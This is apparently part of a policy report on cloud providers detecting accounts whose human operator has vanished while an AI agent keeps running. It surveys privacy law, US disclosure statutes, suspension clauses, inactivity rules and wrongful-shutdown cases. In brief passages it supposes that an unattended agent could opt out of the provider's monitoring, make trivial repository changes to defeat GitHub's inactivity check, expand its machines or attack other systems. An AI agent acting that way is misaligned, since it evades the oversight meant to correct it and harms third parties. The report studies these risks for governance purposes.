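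The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a provider couldn't avoid the rule by having an employee approve every high absence score without looking at the account. AWS states that it does not profile consumers for automated decisions of this kind, as Colorado and Oregon law define them. Those laws exclude people acting in a commercial role, so the statement may not cover a developer who uses the account for business.

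### What regulators have found about cloud telemetry

Regulators have paid more attention to office software than to rented machines, but the objections they raised would apply to both. In 2020, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published its findings on their contract with Microsoft. It concluded that the contract gave Microsoft so much freedom to decide what it did with personal data, and why, that Microsoft could in effect act as a controller. Because the contract followed Microsoft's standard licensing documents, the EDPS expected its findings to matter to other organisations.

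In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the European Commission had broken data protection rules when using Microsoft 365. One reason was that the contract didn't specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes. The EDPS closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission and Microsoft made changes.

The Dutch government raised a similar problem in 2018, when an assessment for its justice ministry found that Microsoft's Office software could send the company up to 25,000 types of event, and that customers had little information about them or control over them. Later Dutch assessments criticised Google for treating itself as the controller of data about how people used its office software. Google now offers some organisations a Service Data Addendum, which makes the organisation a controller of the Service Data and allows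 Google to use it for a narrower set of purposes than usual. Google would have to check those terms before searching for absent operators in such an organisation.

None of these cases concerned a search for absent operators, so they don't settle whether one would be lawful. But they suggest that European regulators would object if a provider relied on a general promise to "improve security". The provider would be safer naming the purpose, listing the few records involved and saying who sees the result.

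### Telling authorities and other companies in the United States

The main US law on disclosing cloud records, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, applies to companies that offer communication, storage or processing services to the public. It does not stop them from analysing their own records of customers' sign-ins, but it limits voluntary disclosure depending on what they disclose and to whom.

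| Recipient | Contents of communications and stored files | Customer records, such as sign-in times |
|---|---|---|
| US federal, state or local agency | Only under an exception | Only under an exception |
| Private company or person | Only under an exception | Allowed by this Act |

If AWS decided that the example account was unattended, the Act would let it tell the company whose language model the agent uses, which could then cut the agent off. AWS could also ask the host of the code repository whether the developer had approved anything lately, which would resolve one of the main uncertainties in the account records. Neither company would need an emergency or a court order. But AWS would still have to comply with its own privacy notice, and with the GDPR if it applied. The notice allows disclosure to protect the security of others and exchanges with other companies to prevent fraud. The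 first provision might cover an agent that was attacking people, but neither would cover one that was answering questions correctly.

AWS could not normally give the same information to the police or a regulator on its own initiative. The exceptions are if the customer consents, if disclosure is necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property, or if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. An absent operator is not an emergency in itself, and an agent that was sending spam or wasting money would not normally create one. An agent that was interfering with a hospital's systems might, and the operator's absence would then matter because there would be nobody to phone to stop the agent.

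Investigators can also use a subpoena, which a judge doesn't always have to approve, to obtain a customer's name, session times and durations, network addresses and means of payment. A provider would use these signals, among others, to look for an absent operator. More detailed records, such as a log of configuration changes, generally require a court order based on specific facts. The Act therefore restricts a provider that wants to report its suspicions voluntarily more than it restricts an investigator who already has a case.

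The distinction between government and private recipients also offers less protection than it seems to. A private company that isn't covered by the Act can often pass on what it receives. The Act also defines government as US federal, state and local agencies, so it doesn't appear to bar providers from voluntarily disclosing customer records to a foreign government, although other laws may.

A second US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, gives companies some protection from lawsuits when they share "cyber threat indicators" with each other or the government. These include signs of malicious scanning, methods of getting past security controls and the addresses of machines that control an attack. Companies must first remove any personal information they know is not directly related to the threat. If somebody had hijacked the agent's machine, its network address could qualify.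 A record that the developer hadn't signed in for 90 days probably wouldn't, because it describes a person's habits rather than an attack.

This protection may also lapse. The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for a few months. In early 2026 Congress extended it again, but only until 30 September 2026. A company that wanted to rely on the law in December 2026 would first have to confirm that Congress had renewed it.

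### Telling only the customer

Google's recommender sends its findings only to the customer. This avoids most questions about disclosure, but it doesn't help when the customer is a lone developer who is gone.

Using account data to look for absent operators works better within a company, but it is less private than it seems. Google Cloud says the data behind each recommendation includes a list of the project's owners and their activities, so an administrator looking for forgotten projects could also see which colleagues had been inactive. The administrator could start looking for a new owner knowing only that a project had no active one, but would then have to ask around to find out who used to run it.

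A provider could do more for lone customers by asking them in advance to name someone it could contact if they disappeared. Google already offers this for personal accounts through Inactive Account Manager. The customer would have agreed to the disclosure, but the people most likely to abandon an account are probably also among the least likely to name a contact.

### Opting out

Google also lets organisations opt out of its insights and recommendations through the Transparency and Control Center. Opting out requires a particular administrative role, so an ordinary project owner may not be able to do it alone.

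Letting customers opt out respects those who object, but the provider can then no longer check their accounts, which may not be typical. Some operators would opt out because they valued privacy, and others because they had something to hide. If the developer opted out on the first day and left a year later, the opt-out could still be in effect, and the provider would have no recommendation to send. An agent with enough permission could presumably opt out as well.

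Requiring customers to opt in would protect privacy further but miss many more absent operators. Companies that already keep good staff records would probably opt in, but most lone developers would never see the setting.

### Keeping coarser dates

A provider could also keep only the date of each person's last sign-in and their usual rate of signing in, and delete the list of individual sign-ins. The formula in the previous section would give the same answer. The provider would have to separate human sign-ins from token renewals before deleting the list, and it would lose any evidence of fixed routines.

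The date of the last sign-in could be approximate too. Suppose a developer who usually signs in once a month last did so on 31 August 2026, and the provider checks on 29 November. With the earlier assumption that 20% of operators leave each year, the formula gives these results:

| What the provider stores | Possible length of the silence | Chance that the developer is still present |
|---|---|---|
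| The exact date | 90 days | 73% |
| The week | 84–90 days | 73–77% |
| The month | 90–120 days | 49–73% |
| The quarter | 60–151 days | 25–89% |

Storing only the week makes almost no difference to detection. Storing only the month is workable if the provider assumes the shortest possible silence, which delays some flags by up to 30 days. A quarter is too coarse to be much use for this developer, though it might be enough for someone who signs in once a year.

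### Deleting records sooner

Google Cloud keeps most types of Service Data for up to 180 days. It keeps some for longer, particularly for security and legal reasons, and usually keeps payment records for at least five years. Its own records of some activity may therefore cover less time than the 400 days of audit logs it shows customers. AWS gives no general retention period and keeps personal information for as long as its purposes require.

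A 180-day log is long enough to show that a weekly visitor has stopped signing in, but too short for someone who signs in once a quarter, who still has about a 73% chance of being present after 180 silent days. After that, the log would contain none of that person's sign-ins, so the provider couldn't use it to tell how long they had been away. If the developer's card expired after 18 months, Google would have a record of the failed payment but might have none of the developer's earlier habits. Keeping the approximate date of each person's last sign-in and their usual sign-in rate would solve most of this problem without keeping the log.

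A provider can also look at the records in stages. It could check every account using only those two numbers, then examine configuration changes or support cases only for accounts that the first check flagged. In the earlier example, about 99% of accounts would get no closer look. However, the first check would miss 5% of unattended accounts, which the more detailed records might have revealed.

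## Contracts and law on suspending an account that seems unattended

A provider that believes nobody is in charge of an account can easily write to the customer, but it needs a contractual right to stop the customer's machines. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft do not list the absence of an operator as a ground for suspending a customer who pays and breaks no rules. However, AWS and Google can end any customer's contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

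### Grounds for suspension

AWS may suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could harm other customers or could be fraudulent. It may also suspend an account for unpaid bills or a material breach of the agreement. The ground that comes closest to covering an absent operator is that the customer has "ceased to operate in the ordinary course". The same clause covers bankruptcy and liquidation, so AWS probably wrote it for failing businesses. It might cover a company that has closed but whose card still works, though applying it to a developer who has lost interest in a side project would be hard to justify.

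AWS also requires every account to have a valid email address, so a customer may be in breach of the agreement if their mail bounces, but not if they simply never read it.

Google comes closest to a rule about absent people. Under the October 2025 edition of its terms, Google Cloud may stop serving a project, on 30 days' notice, if two conditions hold for 60 days:

- the customer hasn't opened Google's console, or the project has sent and received no network traffic;
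- the project has incurred no fees.

The example account would meet the first condition on day 60 because the developer hasn't opened the console. It would not meet the second while Google was charging for two running machines, since any fee prevents Google from using the clause. But the first condition needs only one of its two parts, so Google could use the clause against a busy project that ran entirely within a free allowance. No other clause in the three contracts would let a provider remove an active workload because its operator had stopped visiting.

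An earlier edition of Google Cloud's terms had a ground similar to AWS's, letting either side end the agreement at once if the other ceased its business operations. Google Cloud lists the removal of termination for insolvency among its October 2025 changes, and the wording about ceasing operations was removed at the same time. The terms changed again in September 2026 but kept the inactivity clause. According to ConductAtlas (2026), Google can now suspend some customers who seem unlikely to pay and can terminate immediately for a breach that it reasonably considers impossible to cure.

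Microsoft's March 2019 online subscription agreement allows suspension for inactivity only on free and trial subscriptions. Microsoft can suspend a paid subscription if the customer doesn't pay, breaches the agreement or doesn't respond to an infringement claim, or if suspension is needed to prevent unauthorised access to data. It must suspend only as much of the service as necessary, and only for as long as the reason lasts. Microsoft's *For Online Services* sets a similar limit on suspensions for violating its acceptable use policy.

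### Ending the contract and deleting the data

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft (2019 agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground closest to an absent operator | Customer has stopped operating normally | No console visits and no fees for 60 days | Inactivity, for free and trial subscriptions only |
| Notice before suspension | May be immediate | 24 hours to correct a policy violation; none in urgent cases | 30 days for non-payment; otherwise some notice unless urgent |
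| Ending a paid contract without a reason | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice | No such right |
| Data afterwards | Kept for 30 days, unless AWS ended the contract for cause | Customer loses access when the contract ends | Microsoft may delete it if the customer leaves a suspension unresolved for 60 days |

AWS and Google Cloud can end a customer's contract without a reason, so it matters less that their terms lack a specific ground for acting against an unattended account. Microsoft's newer customer agreement also lets either side end it without cause on 60 days' notice, though existing subscriptions run to the end of their term.

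Notice gives an absent developer little protection because Google, like AWS, treats a notice as received when it sends the email. The 30 days would run even if no one opened the message.

How a provider closes an account can also determine whether the data survives. If AWS ended the example contract without giving a reason, the developer would get 30 days' notice and then another 30 days before AWS removed any content because of the termination. If AWS instead suspended the account because the customer had stopped operating, and nobody fixed the problem within 30 days, AWS could terminate for cause and would have no duty under the agreement to keep the content for the extra 30 days. An absent developer can't fix the problem, so termination without a stated reason is safer for the data.

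Microsoft usually does more for customers than the 2019 agreement requires. When a customer ends a subscription, Microsoft keeps the data for 90 days so that the customer can extract it, and deletes it within 180 days unless the law requires or allows longer retention.

A provider could also give itself the grounds for suspension it lacks by adding a yearly confirmation requirement to its terms. AWS treats continued use as acceptance of new terms, so the agent's activity would bind the absent developer to a requirement that only the developer could meet. A court might not enforce such a term against someone who had never seen it, but a provider that announced the change widely and allowed a long time to respond would have a clearer basis for suspending the account than it has now.

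### Rules that already act on inactivity

Several companies do withdraw services when people stop using them. Each defines activity differently.

| Service | What counts as activity | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's scheduled jobs in public repositories | Activity in the repository, such as a change to the code | 60 days | GitHub disables the schedule |
| Google's personal accounts | Use while signed in, such as reading email or searching | 2 years | Google may delete the account and its contents |
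| Google's OAuth clients | An edit to the settings or an exchange of a token | 6 months | Google may delete the client |
| Oracle's free virtual machines | Enough use of the processor, network or, on some machines, memory | 7 days | Oracle may reclaim the machine |

GitHub's rule is the closest to a check for absent operators, because it stops jobs that still work. According to its documentation, GitHub disables scheduled jobs in a public repository if the repository has had no activity for 60 days, even if the jobs have run successfully every night. If the developer in the example had scheduled the nightly deployment this way, GitHub would have disabled it around day 60, but the agent would have kept running on AWS. The rule is easy to get around, because developers have published tools that make a trivial change to the repository before the limit. An agent with access to the code could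 do the same.

GitHub also disables a job's schedule if the last person to edit it is removed from the organisation that owns the repository. Somebody with permission then has to edit the schedule to restart it. This makes a current member take responsibility for the job, but like Microsoft's search for ownerless agents, it works only if the organisation keeps its membership up to date.

Google's inactivity policy for personal accounts counts many kinds of activity as use, including watching a YouTube video or signing in to another company's website with a Google account. It also exempts accounts with an ongoing subscription, so a recurring payment can keep an account open even if nobody is using it. Google announced the policy in 2023, mainly as a security measure, after finding that abandoned accounts were at least ten times less likely than active ones to have two-step verification. The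 policy doesn't cover accounts that belong to companies or schools.

Oracle decides whether a free machine is idle only by how heavily it is used. The machine counts as idle if, over seven days, processor use stays below 20% for 95% of the time and network use is also below 20%. On machines with a certain type of processor, memory use must be below 20% too. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a language model could therefore count as idle even if its operator checked on it every hour, while a forgotten program doing useless calculations at full speed would not.

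Microsoft's practice is harder to establish. According to a reply on its question-and-answer site, an organisation has 20 days to recover an Entra directory blocked for inactivity before Microsoft permanently deletes it. According to another reply there, a customer must file a support request to unblock a subscription blocked for long-term inactivity. Neither reply defines inactivity or concerns a customer who is paying for busy machines.

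Most of these rules cover free or idle resources because the provider benefits from removing them. An idle free machine uses capacity that a paying customer could rent, and an abandoned personal account can be hijacked. A busy account with a working card brings in revenue, and the customer may have good reasons never to log in. The provider therefore has little commercial reason to check for an absent operator in the accounts where an agent could do the most.

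### When a provider stops the wrong workload

There is no public record of a large provider shutting down a busy, paying account because its operator seemed absent. Mistakes in similar cases show the harm that a policy of doing so could cause.

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, lost a large set of machines at Google Cloud in May 2024. Members could not use their online accounts for about a week. Google said its staff had set up the system a year earlier with an internal tool and left one field blank. The tool therefore applied a fixed term of one year, and the machines were deleted automatically when it ended. UniSuper received no warning because Google's systems sent warnings only for deletions that customers requested.

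UniSuper recovered with the help of backups held at Google and at another company. Google called the incident isolated, withdrew the tool and checked its other customers' systems for the same setting. Nobody had judged UniSuper to be inactive, but a rule that deletes unattended accounts would rely on the same mechanism that caused the damage, in which software acts on a timer set much earlier without any check that the result makes sense.

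The case of Abdelkader Boudih, an open-source developer, is closer to a mistaken finding that the operator was absent. In July 2025 he reported that AWS had closed his ten-year-old account and deleted his data after a dispute over verification. He said another person had been paying his bills and had since disappeared. AWS asked him to prove his identity. One request expired before he answered it, and AWS closed the account after he had sent documents. AWS told reporters that it had followed its standard security procedure for accounts that fail verification, and denied that a system error was to blame. In August, after an AWS employee took up the case, Boudih announced that AWS had restored his data.

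Here the payer had gone but the operator was still present, the opposite of what a search for absent operators looks for. The missed deadline was evidence that something was wrong with the account, but it would have been poor evidence that nobody was running it.

Suspending one person's account can also stop work that a whole team depends on. According to its suspension guidelines, Google Cloud suspends a project and shuts down its workloads if it suspends the project's only owner. Alessandro Venier, who leads a digital analytics team, described a similar failure on Google's forum. His team's database and dashboard stopped working because the account that created the project was suspended, for reasons the team didn't know. He wrote that Google's support staff never replied and that the team fixed the problem by getting the account reinstated. Another customer in the discussion took a few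 months to regain access.

Under the contracts, customers bear most of the losses from such mistakes. All three providers exclude claims for lost profits and generally cap their liability at what the customer paid over 12 months. A developer who spends $100 a month could recover at most about $1,200, even if the agent supported a business worth far more. People who use the agent usually have no contract with the provider. Bad publicity probably deters providers more than the prospect of paying damages, but it protects large customers, such as pension funds, better than lone developers.

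### Reasons for a suspension under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to companies that host information for others, including cloud providers. If a host suspends a customer's service or account because the customer's information is illegal or breaks the host's terms, Article 17 requires the host to explain why. The explanation must cover the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation in the decision and the ways to challenge it.

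This duty would apply if AWS suspended the agent for publishing illegal material. It probably wouldn't apply if AWS acted only because the developer had stopped signing in, since that reason doesn't concern the information AWS hosts. Data protection law would partly fill this gap by letting the developer ask about an automated decision, at least in serious cases. Neither law helps much if nobody reads the mailbox that receives the explanation.

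### Retrieving data under EU law

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to move to another provider. Google Cloud added terms for the Act that month. Contracts must allow customers at least 30 days to retrieve their data after the move. But the customer has to start the move, which an absent developer won't do. The 30 days also don't clearly apply when the provider ends the contract.

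Another part of the Act may offer more protection. It presumes that some terms about data are unfair if one business imposes them on another. These include terms that stop a customer from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable time after the contract ends, or that let the provider terminate at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds. A provider that deleted a paying business's data immediately because nobody had signed in would have trouble defending the term it relied on. It is an open question whether 30 days is reasonable for a customer on long leave.

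### Whether providers must know their customers

A provider could contact absent operators more easily if it had verified their identities. Banks have to verify their customers' identities, but most cloud providers in the United States and Europe don't have to.

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report some of those who trained large AI models. The proposal relied on two presidential orders. President Trump revoked the one behind the AI reports in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. He left the other order, from 2021, in place, but the proposal doesn't seem to have become binding.

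EU law requires online marketplaces to collect and check traders' details, and it requires companies that register internet domain names to have procedures for verifying who is registering them. Neither duty applies to renting out a virtual machine.

India went further in 2022, when its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered providers of cloud services and virtual servers to record validated names, addresses and phone numbers for their customers, and to keep them for at least five years after a customer leaves. A validated phone number would give a provider another way to reach the developer, but it wouldn't show that the developer was in charge of anything, because the order concerns who rented the machine. None of these rules requires a provider to check that the person is still there.

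### Choosing a response

Stopping a workload is one of several possible responses, and the provider can start with the ones that are easiest to undo.

| Response | Can the provider undo it? | Harm if an operator is present | Harm to people who use the workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Nothing to undo | A minute's reading | None |
| Request for confirmation | Nothing to undo, if silence has no automatic result | A few minutes' work | None |
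| Spending cap | Yes, by raising the cap | The workload can't grow when it needs to | Little, until the workload reaches the cap |
| Pause with data kept | Mostly | An outage, and some repair work | The service stops |
| Deletion | No, after any recovery period | Possibly permanent loss | The service stops, perhaps for good |

A request for confirmation works better if the agent can't answer it, for example if it requires a physical security key or a call to a phone number on file. The provider should also accept a reply that confirms someone is present but asks to be left alone, since customers don't have to justify rarely using the console.

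The effect of a spending cap depends on what happens when the account reaches it. On Azure subscriptions that come with a fixed credit, Microsoft disables the whole subscription for the rest of the billing period once the customer has used the credit. For an agent's users, this has the same effect as pausing the account. Under a gentler cap, the provider would let existing machines run but refuse requests for new ones. This would stop an unattended agent from expanding without cutting off anyone who relied on it, but would not prevent harm the agent could cause with the machines it already had.

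Pausing an account is not always fully reversible. According to Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*, when Microsoft disables a subscription, virtual machines stop, temporary network addresses return to the common pool and storage becomes read-only. Microsoft then deletes everything after 1 to 90 days, depending on the type of subscription. Somebody who reactivated the subscription before then would get the stored data back but might have to repair connections that relied on the old addresses. Messages that customers sent to the agent in the meantime could be lost.

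Suspending an account can also help show whether the agent still has an operator. IT departments sometimes switch off a server they can't identify to see who complains, a practice called a "scream test". Complaints from the agent's users would show that people wanted the service, but only a complaint from someone who could restart or change the agent would show that it had an operator.

When a customer shuts down a Google Cloud project, Google allows 30 days to restore it, but warns that some resources, including stored files, may disappear sooner. Thirty days is enough for someone who notices the next morning that they deleted the wrong project, but short for someone who didn't know about the deletion, such as a developer on two months' parental leave or a company that uses a project once a year. A provider that deletes a project because it seems unattended should therefore keep the data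 much longer than one that deletes at the customer's request, especially since storing the disks of two small machines costs far less than running them.

The more likely the provider's flags are to be wrong, the less drastic its response should be. In the earlier invented example, only about 9% of flagged accounts were unattended, so pausing all of them would stop about ten attended workloads for each unattended one. If a wrongful pause did as much harm as a correct one prevented, the provider would need to be more than 50% sure that an account was unattended before pausing it. It would need to be far surer before permanently deleting anything, because a mistake could destroy a business. These thresholds would fall if the agent were dangerous, since the harm prevented would be greater.

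### The example account

Suppose AWS notices after 180 days that the developer's password and laptop key have gone unused. It could respond in stages:

1. Email every contact on the account and put a notice in the console, asking whether anyone is in charge.
2. If nobody answers, try the phone number and repeat the request over about three months, which allows for a long holiday or most periods of leave.
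3. If there is still no answer, refuse new machines but let the two existing ones run.
4. Pause the machines only if AWS also has a contractual ground, such as an unpaid bill, and keep the disks.
5. Delete the disks after several more months without contact.

The first two steps don't depend on the suspension clauses. It is less clear whether the third does. AWS already limits how many machines an account can run, and lowering that limit might not count as a suspension, but a customer who was still present could object.

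The fourth step might have to wait until the card expires after 18 months. If the payment then fails, AWS can suspend the account for non-payment. Based on the earlier figures, the chance that the account is unattended after a month of unanswered warnings is only 16% if one in 1,000 busy accounts is unattended, and 91% if one in 20 is. AWS could reasonably pause the machines in either case, because a customer who doesn't pay has no claim to free computing. Deleting the data soon afterwards would be hard to justify if the chance is only 16%.

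If the card network supplies new card details and the payment succeeds, AWS has no breach to act on. It could still end the contract on 30 days' notice, but the agent's users would lose a working service, probably because AWS had guessed wrong about the developer. As long as the agent did no harm, AWS would do better to keep the limit on new machines and continue looking for the developer.

If the agent began attacking other companies' systems, AWS could immediately suspend the account on security grounds, whether or not the developer was still there. A developer who was present could then remove the faulty program and ask AWS to lift the suspension. If nobody did, the 30 days allowed for a remedy would pass, and AWS could terminate the contract for cause without promising to keep the data.
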